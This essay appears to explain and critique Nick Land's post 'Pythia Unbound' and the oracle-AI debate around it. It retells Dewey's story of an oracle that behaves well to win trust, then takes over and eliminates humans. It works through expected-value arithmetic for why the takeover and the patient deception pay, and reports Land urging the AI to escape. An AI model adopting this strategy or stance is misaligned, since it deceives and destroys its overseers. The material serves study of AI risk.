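# Nick Land's "Pythia Unbound": an accelerationist reading of the oracle AI story

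## Oracle AI, Friendly AI and Nick Land before the post

"Pythia Unbound" is a short post that the English philosopher Nick Land published in 2013 on his blog Outside in, which readers often call Xenosystems. It discusses a story about an oracle AI, a proposed superintelligence that can act on the world only by answering questions. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the story as a warning, but Land takes the machine's side. He uses the name of the Pythia, the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, for a superintelligence that follows its own course.

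The post brings together two lines of thought. A small group of researchers, mostly in Oxford and California, asked how people could keep a machine far cleverer than themselves from doing harm. Land had argued since the early 1990s that such a machine was already building itself and that people would not be able to hold it back.

### The intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "superintelligence" as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to social skills. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, adopts his definition. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe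 from an "intelligence explosion".

That phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than every person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned this. The argument establishes that each machine could improve on the last, but leaves open by how much and how fast. The process runs away if each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, but levels off if improvements get harder to find faster than the designer gets cleverer. An answer seemed decades away, since participants in a 2011 conference at Oxford gave 2050 as the median date for an even chance of human-level machine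 intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, coined the term Friendly AI for a superintelligence built to keep goals that are good for humans. Much of the difficulty is in keeping them, because no decision theory of the time could guarantee that a machine would hold on to its goals while it rewrote its own code. Specifying the right goals is also hard, because the machine would act on what its programmers wrote, not what they intended, and could find solutions they had not thought of. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence given the task of maximising human happiness might rewire people's brains so that they feel happiest sitting in jars, because that could be less work than building a world they would enjoy.

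Another problem is whose values the machine should have. If the ancient Greeks had been able to give a superintelligence their values, they would have locked in the morals of ancient Greece, and people today have no better reason than the Greeks did to think that their own morals are final. Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a first machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and the superintelligence would take its goals from the result. MIRI acknowledged that humanity's wishes might never converge on anything coherent.

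### Why a clever machine might want anything at all

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that "more or less any final goal" could in principle be combined with more or less any level of intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and meant it to answer the objection that such an intelligent mind would see for itself what is good. An agent wants a final goal, or terminal goal, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculating pi for ever.

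The thesis is about what is logically possible, and it does not predict which goals real machines will have. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

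Bostrom draws part of his support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. But Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Or it might be superb at planning but unable to grasp moral facts. Some philosophers would call such an agent less than fully rational, but it would be no less dangerous. This defence succeeds because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. Land's later attack, an argument he called the will-to-think, was about whether an intelligence that can revise itself would leave its own ends alone.

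If nearly any goal is possible, it might seem that nobody could predict anything about how a superintelligence would behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued otherwise. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described certain aims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have, and called them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in a talk of March 2008 that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built to play chess:

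- A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
- Better algorithms would improve all its future games, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.
- A rewrite that altered its goal would, by the standard of the goal it has now, ruin everything it did afterwards, so it has a reason to protect that goal.
- More matter, energy and computing time would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and the goal of playing chess includes no concern for whoever had them first.

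None of this requires malice or a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the reasoning about the off switch, while people at some of his lectures had stood up red in the face and screamed at him.

The drives have exceptions. An agent might, for instance, deliberately add a taste for revenge to its own goals because this would deter enemies who knew of it. Bostrom restated the idea more cautiously as "instrumental convergence", the claim that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and observed that nobody would say adults have a drive to file a tax return, though most have good reason to do so.

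### The case for an oracle

Building an oracle looked like a more modest goal than building a Friendly AI. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, credits the name to Bostrom and says the idea is regularly proposed as a solution to the Friendly AI problem. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) treated it most fully in *Thinking Inside the Box*, turning to it because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved harder than expected.

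An oracle is attractive because it produces only answers, which a person can doubt, check against other evidence and decline to act on. A machine that runs factories or trades on markets would act directly on any flaw in its goals. The oracle's builders would still get most of what they wanted, since a good enough answer could include a drug design or a proof. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such a machine might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. They considered physical confinement, which the field calls "boxing", as well as which questions were safe to ask and the chance that the oracle would manipulate its questioners.

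MIRI was more doubtful. It argued that the owners would always be tempted to let the machine out, because whatever they built it to do, it would do better with an internet connection and more resources. It also argued that confining one laboratory's AI would not stop other groups from building their own superintelligences within weeks or decades. A third objection was that every answer gives the machine a chance to influence the person who reads it. Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, became the best-known argument that confinement is unreliable.

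Omohundro's reasoning gives an oracle a motive to escape. A machine whose goal is to give accurate answers can give better ones with more computing power, and it can't give any if someone turns it off. Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. This reasoning applies only if the oracle is an agent, meaning that it has a goal and plans how to achieve it. A program that answered questions without planning would have no reason to escape, and much of the disagreement over oracles is about whether a superintelligence could work that way.

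### Land at Warwick

Land came to artificial intelligence from continental philosophy, which he taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In the spring of 1994 he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at the Virtual Futures conference there. According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), the talk began at ten in the morning, and most of the audience of academics, artists, hackers and DJs were worn out from a rave the night before. The following year Land and the theorist Sadie Plant started the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU). *China's Sonic Fictions* describes it as an interdisciplinary group of cultural theorists associated with the philosophy department. The unit mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, dance music and the occult, and later published "Meltdown" in its own series of texts.

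Land's *Meltdown* opens with the Earth already captured by a "technocapital singularity". In his account, it began in the Renaissance, when new methods of calculation and ocean navigation combined with trade. Commerce paid for technology, technology extended commerce, and each round came faster than the one before. As this continues, "markets learn to manufacture intelligence", while governments grow more paranoid and try to regain control. Good's explosion is the same kind of loop, but it starts when engineers finish a particular machine, whereas Land describes a whole economy that has been improving itself for five hundred years.

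Land therefore argued that capitalism is an artificial intelligence assembling itself, the thesis for which his 1990s writing is best known. His 1993 essay "Machinic Desire" describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In "Meltdown", capital is "non-instrumental", meaning that it is nobody's tool, and its function cannot be separated from its formation because it functions by making more of itself. People matter to this process only as long as it needs their labour and spending. Land calls man "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." If Bostrom asked what final goal such a system had, Land would answer that it has none beyond its own growth.

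The talk also has a passage on AI in the ordinary sense that comes close to the oracle story. Land predicts that artificial intelligence will appear as someone's property, a slave chained up in "Asimov-ROM", with police already waiting for it, and so it "has to be cunning from the start". "Asimov-ROM" refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, stored in the machine's permanent memory. MIRI also thought that such rules would fail, because a superintelligence would find its way around them, and concluded that designers must get the goals right. Land considers the rules part of the Human Security System, his name for the whole apparatus of authority meant to keep humans in charge, and he wants it disabled.

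His politics at this stage came from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In 1972 they asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further. Borrowing a phrase from Nietzsche, they suggested that one should "accelerate the process", and accelerationism takes its name from this idea. In Land's version, capitalism and technology form a single process that drives itself and that nobody should restrain.

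"Meltdown" is a performance in the slang of cyberpunk novels. It offers very little argument for these claims and no evidence for its history. It does list dates for the thresholds at which the process tightens: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The gaps halve each time, from 256 years down to one, so the series runs out in 2012. As a forecast of the end of human history, it had failed a year before Land wrote about Pythia.

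### Shanghai and neoreaction

Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown in the early 2000s and later moved to Shanghai. The podcast Other Life treats the move as a sign of how seriously he meant the line "Neo-China arrives from the future" in "Meltdown". He resurfaced in the 2010s "in the neoreactionary blogosphere", as Spike Art Magazine put it, with a pro-market, anti-human programme.

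Neoreaction is an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian current of online political thought. The American programmer Curtis Yarvin began it on his blog Unqualified Reservations, writing as Mencius Moldbug. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* names the blog as an inspiration for Land's writing. Yarvin argued that universities and the press form an unacknowledged ruling church, which he called the Cathedral, and that states would do better under a chief executive, like companies. Land set out his version in "The Dark Enlightenment", a 2012 series of essays whose title became a second name for neoreaction. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, describes neoreactionaries as online right-wingers sceptical of liberal democracy.

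Land's new politics served his earlier thesis. He thought democratic governments taxed and regulated the process he had spent the 1990s urging on, because they answered to voters who wanted benefits soon. He had once expected bacteria, hackers and runaway markets to break the Human Security System. Now he looked to small states run as businesses, and to the freedom of people and money to leave for a better one. He brought this outlook to Outside in.

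Land calls that outlook Social Darwinist, meaning that Darwinian selection applies to human beings without limit and that everything of value, including intelligence, came out of enormous slaughter. Neoreaction includes ethno-nationalists, religious traditionalists and the "techno-commercialists," among whom Land counts himself. In later posts he distanced himself from the ethno-nationalists, rejecting white nationalism as the kind of revolutionary populism that neoreaction existed to oppose. He also objected to their hostility to cosmopolitan openness, but not to racial theory as such. In his own writing he took up scientific racism and eugenics, and he coined the term "hyper-racism" for part of it.

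## What the post says and where its oracle comes from

Land's post responds to a few paragraphs from the middle of *Omens*, a long essay by Ross Andersen about human extinction. The online magazine Aeon published the essay in February 2013. Andersen had spent a week in Oxford with Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and had talked to several of his colleagues. The essay covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, engineered diseases and the lack of any sign of life elsewhere in the galaxy.

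Most of those paragraphs are in the words of Daniel Dewey, a former Google software engineer at the institute who had written a paper on the motivations of intelligent agents. He told Andersen that "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". His reasoning was similar to Omohundro's about the chess robot. He thought a machine acting on such motivations would take the resources it needed and give people no more thought than builders give an ant colony.

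### Dewey's story

Andersen introduces the oracle as the kind of AI that sensible people might build. He writes that no rational community would hand its civilisation over to a machine, and that few would build a "genie" that granted wishes by inventing new technologies. But someone might think an oracle was safe if its only tool were a small speaker or a text channel. He credits Bostrom with the name and mentions Pythia when explaining it.

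Dewey's oracle is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring it a reward. Its builders put a button on its side and press it whenever the machine gets an engineering problem right. The oracle's goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future. People would expect it to do this by solving engineering problems, and for a long time it does. When asked for a flying car, it adds safety features nobody had thought of. It lengthens lives and gets people into space, so they use it more and tell it more about the world.

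One day they ask it to cure a rare disease. It gives them a design, which they trust and make, but the result is a tool that the oracle controls and can use to build any technology. It converts much of the Earth into machines that guard the button and press it as fast as they can. Then it lists threats to future presses, with humans near the top, and moves on to asteroids and the eventual expansion of the Sun.

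The oracle only gives answers and never breaks out by force. People carry out the decisive step for it. Years of good answers have taught them to stop checking, and they can't tell what the design really does, so they lose the usual safeguard of an oracle, which is that people can check an answer before they act on it. Their experience with the machine doesn't help either, because an oracle that meant well would have given the same answers up to that day as one waiting for its chance.

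The story soon circulated separately from the essay. *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, a post on the blog Kottke, quoted it in full and called it the most harrowing thing the blogger had read in months.

### Why the takeover pays

Dewey gave no figures, but invented ones illustrate why his machine turns on its owners. Suppose honest service brings the oracle 1,000 button presses a year and the owners would keep it running for a century, for a total of 100,000 presses. Suppose also that after a takeover its machines would press the button a billion times a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the first year alone would bring about 3 × 10^16 presses.

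A takeover might fail, and the owners would presumably scrap the machine if it did. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt yields *p* × 3 × 10^16 presses on average, counting only that first year. At one chance in a billion, that is about 3 × 10^7 presses, or 300 times what the oracle gets from honest service. Staying honest would get it more presses only if its chance of success were below about three in a trillion.

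The same reasoning explains why the oracle is patient and behaves well for so long. Andersen gives the Earth four billion years before the Sun swallows it, so waiting ten years would lose the oracle only one part in 400 million of its possible presses. If it used ten more years to win people's trust, and this raised its chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent, its expected number of presses would be about nine times as high.

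The result depends heavily on the oracle's goal having no ceiling. If only the first 100,000 presses counted, the oracle could collect them all in a century of honest service, and a takeover would add little except protection against somebody removing the button early. Making the oracle impatient would help much less. If it valued each year's presses at half the value of the year before, honest service would be worth about 2,000 presses in total, which is still tiny compared with 3 × 10^16 in a single year. The example also assumes that the oracle would risk everything for a minute chance of an enormous prize, which few people would do.

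Dewey also assumes that a machine rewarded by a button would come to want the presses themselves, and doesn't try to show that training would produce this goal. The machine's builders meant the presses to stand for correct answers. A machine that wanted correct answers would have no use for a planet full of button-pressers, though by Omohundro's argument it might still want the planet for computing power.

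Andersen then imagines keeping the oracle safe by sealing it in a mountain vault in Alaska, surrounded by explosives and shielded so that it can't send radio signals. It may answer only yes or no, and its keepers reset it after every question so that it can't make long plans. Dewey was not reassured, and said its builders were putting a very intelligent enemy in a cage. The machine would still need information about the world, and it might notice people using technologies they could never have invented by themselves. It could then guess that it had run before and start leaving messages for its later selves.

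Andersen himself adds the danger that a superintelligence's scientific discoveries could destabilise humans, who take centuries to absorb a new picture of the universe. A superintelligence with a gift for science might work out all of evolutionary theory and cosmology within microseconds and then keep going.

Dewey was less certain than his story suggests. When Andersen asked him whether AI was the most severe threat of the near future, he said he wasn't sure and called it "a hypothesis we are holding lightly".

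### Land's reply

Land takes the story as good news. Most readers now meet his post in a LessWrong compendium that conveys what he said but rewords it, so it is a poor guide to his phrasing. In that version, he greets the oracle with "You go girl!" and tells it to ignore the button, raise its own intelligence and turn the solar system into computing matter, because imbeciles, he says, have controlled the Earth for long enough. He then discusses Dewey's cage and Andersen's lines about superhuman thinking, and ends by asking whether anyone has ever presented the cosmic case for human extinction more lucidly.

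Land's closing question is meant to mock the essay, since Andersen and Dewey were describing something they hoped to prevent. He hardly argues for the opposite view. He relies on a judgement that more intelligence is better than less, whoever has it and whatever happens to everyone else, and the post gives readers who don't already share that judgement no reason to adopt it.

Land's solar system of computing matter has a counterpart elsewhere in *Omens*, where Andersen describes how a mature human civilisation might spread through the galaxy. He says that it could turn its materials into a "Jupiter brain", a vast structure built to think the deepest possible thoughts until the end of time. Land and Andersen therefore imagine similar distant futures, but they disagree about whether it matters that human beings reach them.

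It is hard to see why the oracle would take Land's advice, since an oracle that counts presses scores nothing by ignoring the button. It would raise its own intelligence, and perhaps turn whole planets into computers, for as long as this brought more presses or protected the button better. Once another pressing machine was worth more to it than another computer, it would build the pressing machine. It would also resist any change to its program that made it lose interest in the button, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist losing interest in chess. By its current standard, such a change would lose 3 × 10^16 presses in the first year.

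Land therefore needs a separate reason why the oracle would drop its goal. He offered one in other posts, where he argued that intelligence is the only aim a mind can consistently put first, but in "Pythia Unbound" he only tells the oracle to drop it. The omission hardly matters if the post is a wish, because Land can prefer an outcome without expecting it, but a prediction would need that reason.

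His use of the name Pythia suggests that he meant it at least partly as a prediction, but Dewey's oracle never follows a course of its own. It gets rid of its makers and then spends billions of years serving a button that they attached to its side. Dewey would object to this ending because the people are gone, while Land objects because the oracle still serves the button.

### Whose words are whose

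Andersen puts the oracle story in quotation marks and attributes it to Dewey. Some readers take it to be Bostrom's, which is an easy mistake because Andersen credits Bostrom with the name immediately before Dewey begins to speak. The LessWrong text adds to the confusion by describing Land as addressing "Bostrom's hypothetical Oracle AI".

Land's direct source was the essay in Aeon, though descriptions of the post also commonly trace it to Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays. Yudkowsky's work is part of the background to the whole discussion, but the AI in his role-plays asks to be released, and Dewey's oracle never does. Andersen comes closer to the role-plays when he worries that the machine might promise a guard riches or a cure for a sick child.

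Most of what the compendium prints as "Pythia Unbound" follows that essay closely. The opening retells Dewey's story in the same order, from the button to the expansion of the Sun. Dewey's sentence about the cage appears word for word, though the compendium attributes it only to "one researcher". The compendium also changes some details. Its machines press the button billions of times a second, where Dewey said only "as fast as possible", and Andersen's microseconds become seconds.

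Most likely, Land quoted the essay at length and added a few lines of his own, and the rewording then merged the quotations with his commentary. In that case, the parable is Dewey's, the passage on superhuman thinking is Andersen's, and Land contributed the title, the message to the machine and the final question. The compendium's editor later praised the opening for describing the opposing view in a way its supporters would accept. Land deserves less credit for this if the description came from one of those supporters.

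The post's exact date is unconfirmed. Land started the blog in 2013, and he can't have written the post before "Omens" came out in February of that year. The blog went dormant and then disappeared. Land's *Xenosystems Fragments* (2023), from the small publisher West Martian, is a selection of posts recovered after what the publisher calls the blog's "ultimate deletion". Passage Publishing later published a second selection, *Xenosystems*, which arranges excerpts by theme over 338 pages.

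It is unclear whether the Passage book includes "Pythia Unbound". The publisher's description doesn't mention it, and neither does *Book review* (jessicata, 2024), a long LessWrong essay from September 2024 that discusses Land's posts on intelligence and values one by one. That is only weak evidence that the book leaves it out, because a reviewer could easily pass over such a short piece. A commenter on the review who wanted to read Land's arguments against the orthogonality thesis found the original posts in the Internet Archive. An archived copy of "Pythia Unbound" would settle its date and wording.

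The LessWrong compendium came later, and its editor said that interest in jessicata's essays had prompted it. The editor admitted to selecting and arranging the posts and to removing obscure references, but called the result a faithful rendition and did not mention rewriting Land's sentences. Yet the sentences differ from the originals. In one passage of "Will-to-Think", the argument is the same but almost every phrase has changed. Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. In the original, which the commenter under the review quoted, the pill may lead Gandhi "to revise his volitional orientation". In the compendium it may lead to "radical revisions in his values".

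Other passages that jessicata or the commenter quoted from Land show the same kind of change:

| Post | Land's wording | Wording in the compendium |
|---|---|---|
| "Hell-Baked" | "no limits relative to us" | "no limits that matter to us" |
| "Against Orthogonality" | "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value" | "except by exaggerating an instrumental one" |
| "Will-to-Think" | "a Boolean dilemma" | "a stark choice" |
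| "Will-to-Think" | "what we really want, is Pythia" | "the Oracle is what we really want" |

Some of these changes are harmless, but others affect how a reader would answer Land. The commenter objected to the word "Boolean", arguing that Gandhi has more than two options, but the word doesn't appear in the compendium. jessicata quotes the line about instrumental values from "Against Orthogonality", while the compendium prints its version under "More thought".

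Land has also become less confident. In the original "Against Orthogonality", he wrote that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". The compendium's text under that title says they are "perhaps" the only real terminal values.

Replacing "Pythia" with "the Oracle" matters most here, because it makes Land seem to recommend the device that the Oxford researchers hoped to keep in its box. He meant a superintelligence that had stopped working for anybody.

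The compendium is therefore a fair guide to the order of Land's thoughts, but it is unreliable on his vocabulary, his tone and how sure he was. Land may well have written "You go girl!" and the line about imbeciles, but until someone checks them against an archived copy, it is safer to attribute them to the compendium.

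## Land's argument against Friendly AI, and whether it holds

In "Pythia Unbound" Land tells the oracle to ignore its button but gives it no reason to. He gave reasons in three other posts on the same blog, "More Thought", "Against Orthogonality" and "Will-to-Think". Their exact dates are unconfirmed, but the last two were online by May 2017. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quoted "Against Orthogonality" at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), and a reader replied with a link to "Will-to-Think". Land was already teaching much the same argument in *Anthropol* (2015), a lecture course that survives in someone else's notes.

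Friendly AI requires only that one goal that is good for humans stay in place while the machine grows more intelligent. To show that the project is impossible rather than just difficult, Land has to show that no mind can keep valuing anything except its own intelligence.

### Are the basic drives the only real goals?

Land starts from basic drives such as self-preservation, which Omohundro and Bostrom treat as means to other goals. In "Against Orthogonality", Land claims that these drives are the only real purposes there are. As evidence, he writes that nature has produced final values only through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that something useful for survival grew until creatures wanted it for its own sake. Parental love is a likely example. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants, so the feeling spread, and parents now love their children without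 thinking about descendants.

Pollack finds this history plausible and also applies it to loyalty, justice and honour. But a goal's origin doesn't determine what its holder wants now. A mother who learns why evolution favoured her affection doesn't start to value her child as a carrier of genes, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of theirs. If people have come to want an instrumental value for its own sake, it has become a final value, and the drives are no longer the only final values.

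In another post, "Stupid Monsters", Land points out that evolution failed to keep humans to the goal of spreading their genes. He concludes that an advanced intelligence would examine whatever goal it had and abandon a stupid one. Yudkowsky cites the same failure as a reason to think it will be hard to give a machine the right goals. The example supports Yudkowsky's argument better. People who use contraception no longer serve the goal of spreading their genes, but most of them have turned to comfort, work and the people they love, and very few have devoted themselves to becoming more intelligent.

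Land could answer that final goals make little practical difference, because any capable mind will spend its time on the drives. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who writes as jessicata, largely agrees. In her review of Land's book, she compares a friendly AI with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent that does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. She expects both to turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the Sun's energy faster and send probes across the galaxy. They would differ over what to build with these resources, perhaps millions of years later. But people alive at the start would notice a difference much sooner. Taylor says that a friendly AI might take humans apart but scan them into a simulation, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to scan them.

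Pollack objects to the premise on different grounds. Land says that a search for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, which Pollack calls a statement of faith. Pollack adds that if Land is right, nothing obliges anyone to put intelligence first either, and he would be free to choose any goal, including loving his neighbour.

### Would a mind that served only itself win?

In "More Thought" Land writes that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself". A mind with an outside goal spends part of its effort on that goal, so he expects a rival that works only on its own intelligence to overtake it. Similarly, in the 2015 lectures he thought the paperclip maximiser an odd candidate for an intelligence explosion, because making paperclips doesn't make it cleverer. The 2026 LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates the idea as a claim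 about which agents survive competition.

The obvious objection is that an agent can improve itself for the sake of its goal. A paperclip maximiser that expects to make far more paperclips once it is cleverer has good reason to spend its first century on research and make none. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would also resist acquiring a new goal. Suppose it expects to end up with 10^32 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and with 10^30 paperclips and a great store of energy if it comes to value energy instead. Because it still cares only about paperclips when it chooses, it gives the stored energy no weight and keeps its goal.

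Land's claim is stronger if pursuing a goal continually uses resources that could go to self-improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pure self-improver reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while its rival uses one per cent of each year's gains to make paperclips and grows by 9.9 per cent. After a thousand years the self-improver is only about two and a half times as large as its rival, but after ten thousand years it is roughly 9,000 times as large. The rival can avoid falling behind by putting off its paperclips, but if the competition never ends it must put them off for ever, which would make it indistinguishable from the mind Land describes.

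But the competition might well end. A singleton is a single power strong enough to prevent any rival from arising, and if a paperclip maximiser became one, it could start making paperclips at any time. Many of the researchers Land was arguing with expected the first superintelligence to reach that position quickly. To answer them, he would have to show that rivals always remain, or that a mind with an outside goal could never get far enough ahead to become a singleton. His history of capitalism describes many competitors, but it doesn't show that there will always be more than one.

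An outside goal may also place another continuing burden on a mind, which has to check that each rewrite of its code leaves the goal intact. Nobody knew how to guarantee that. But Land's ideal mind, devoted to its own intelligence, would need to make the same kind of check, since a careless rewrite could leave it content to stop improving.

### Gandhi and the pill

"Will-to-Think", which Taylor thinks is probably Land's best essay against orthogonality, discusses a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful machine could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He answered, around 2006, that being able to change one's motives is different from having a motive to change them. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he preferred that people not die.

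In later versions, Gandhi is the one offered the pill. In the LessWrong article *preference stability*, he doesn't want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. He knows what it does and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He refuses because that result is bad by his present values. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would refuse to stop wanting paperclips for the same reason.

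Land thinks this example avoids the real problem, because Gandhi can judge the change before it happens. In Land's version, the pill will make Gandhi enormously more intelligent, but it may also change his values, even radically, in ways he can't foresee. Only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning that leads to the new values. Land calls the desire to take the pill the "will-to-think". He asks whether "there is anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing right, and says that any answer except "no" contradicts itself and can't last.

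Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's reasoning, because Gandhi can weigh the risk by his present values. Suppose he would prevent 100 murders without the pill and 1,000 with it if his values survived, but would become a brilliant killer and commit 5,000 if they didn't. At a 10 per cent risk of that, taking the pill prevents 400 murders on average, more than the 100 he would prevent without it, so he should take it. At 20 per cent, it causes a net 200 on average, so he should refuse. The two options are equal at 15 per cent. Land might say that nobody could put a number on the risk, but that would make the decision harder while giving Gandhi little reason to take the pill.

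Wei Dai, the LessWrong commenter who tracked down the archived posts, objected that Gandhi has more options than taking this pill or leaving it. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first try to work out what it means to preserve a value. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions, and only then apply them to his own values. Dai thought Land was overconfident because he had considered none of these options.

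Taylor agreed that Land was overconfident, but answered that the pill stands for ordinary thinking, which makes people more capable and also changes what they value. A Gandhi who spent years on the philosophy of value would, on this view, probably end up with different values. Dai didn't accept that this must happen. Some people think about the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts and decide to keep the values they have. Dai believed these people were too sure of themselves, but their example shows that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking would change a person's values.

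Taylor is surely right that reflection often changes values, which makes it hard to set a machine's goals permanently. But Dai's slower routes would still be worth taking. Unlike Gandhi after he takes Land's pill, someone who changes her mind about eating meat after reading arguments on both sides can usually say what persuaded her, and can stop if the arguments seem to be leading to a monstrous conclusion.

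Land also argues that refusal defeats itself. "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding," he writes. Anyone who reasons about whether to trust reason has already trusted it, so in his view only the side that chooses thought can think its position through. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects thinking altogether, but Yudkowsky doesn't. He wants to think carefully about how to keep certain goals, and a person can rely on thought to answer a question without wanting more thought above everything else.

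Land then falls back on a practical question, "Who's going to win?", and so returns to the argument from competition. Even if the will-to-think won, that wouldn't show that it was right or that anybody should want it. An appeal to the winner also offers no reasons that an opponent could respond to. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), defends his harsh tone towards Land by saying that when a position "immunizes itself against reasons", politeness becomes a form of complicity.

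### From better answers to Pythia

Land concludes that people should want Pythia whatever else they want. In the compendium's wording, a superior mind would solve any problem better, so creating superior minds should come first. The original ends with "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia", from which Land infers that Pythia is what we really want.

The MIRI researchers Land was criticising accept much of the premise. They hoped that a superintelligence with the right goals would help with humanity's other problems, which is largely why they cared about getting the goals right. But a superior mind solves someone's problem only if it takes that problem on. Dewey's oracle could certainly have cured the rare disease, but it sent its owners something else because its goal was to get button presses. A mind that cared only about its own intelligence would be no more interested in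 the disease than the oracle was.

The last inference also mistakes a means for an end. A patient may need surgery to recover, and might say that everything she wants leads through the operating theatre, but she wants the surgery only for the sake of her health, and would call it off if she learned that the surgeon meant to keep her organs. Land could resist the comparison only by insisting that people have no real ends beyond the drives, so his conclusion depends on his opening claim about nature, which is his weakest.

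### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Land describes his position as a diagonal. Bostrom had compared intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph on which almost any point represents a possible agent. Along Land's diagonal, a mind moves towards wanting intelligence as it gains it. According to the notes on his lectures, the word "diagonal" comes from the mathematician Georg Cantor, who showed how to take any list of infinite decimals and construct a number missing from it. Land hoped to find something similarly missing from Bostrom's graph, and proposed the will-to-think, which is both an ability and a desire. Cantor proved that his number differed from every entry on the list, but Land offers no comparable proof that the will-to-think is missing from the graph.

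Taylor thinks both pictures are wrong. In "The Obliqueness Thesis" (2024), she argues that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. She finds no exact statement of Land's view, so she tests her own version, in which final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She also tests two claims of Yudkowsky's. The weaker is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, and the stronger is that such an agent is no harder to create than its goal is to pursue. She rejects the stronger claim but only casts doubt on the weaker one.

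She argues against Land that rationality alone doesn't determine an agent's preferences or starting beliefs. Even a perfectly rational agent, as decision theory describes one, could have any of countless consistent sets of preferences, and any of countless starting beliefs about matters that no evidence will ever settle.

Taylor's argument against Yudkowsky's stronger claim also begins with consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange. A trader could keep offering them the drink they prefer until they ran out of money. More intelligent agents tend to notice and remove such traps, so their preferences become more consistent as they grow more capable. Intelligence and values therefore aren't independent. This is a good point, but it weakens Bostrom's position less than Taylor suggests, because an agent with inconsistent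 preferences that wants paperclips could become consistent and still want them.

Taylor's stronger argument is that learning changes an agent's picture of the world. The agent's values are about things in that picture, and it may learn that those things don't exist or are something else. Human feelings about food, friends and status formed long before anyone knew of atoms, and it is unclear how to apply them to the universe physics describes. In her review, Taylor asks which arrangement of stars into computing matter a rabbit would prefer. The rabbit has no preference, and to form one it would have to change greatly, becoming able to think about stars. Researchers have looked for a general way to carry old values over into a new picture of the world, but Taylor finds the results so far unsatisfying.

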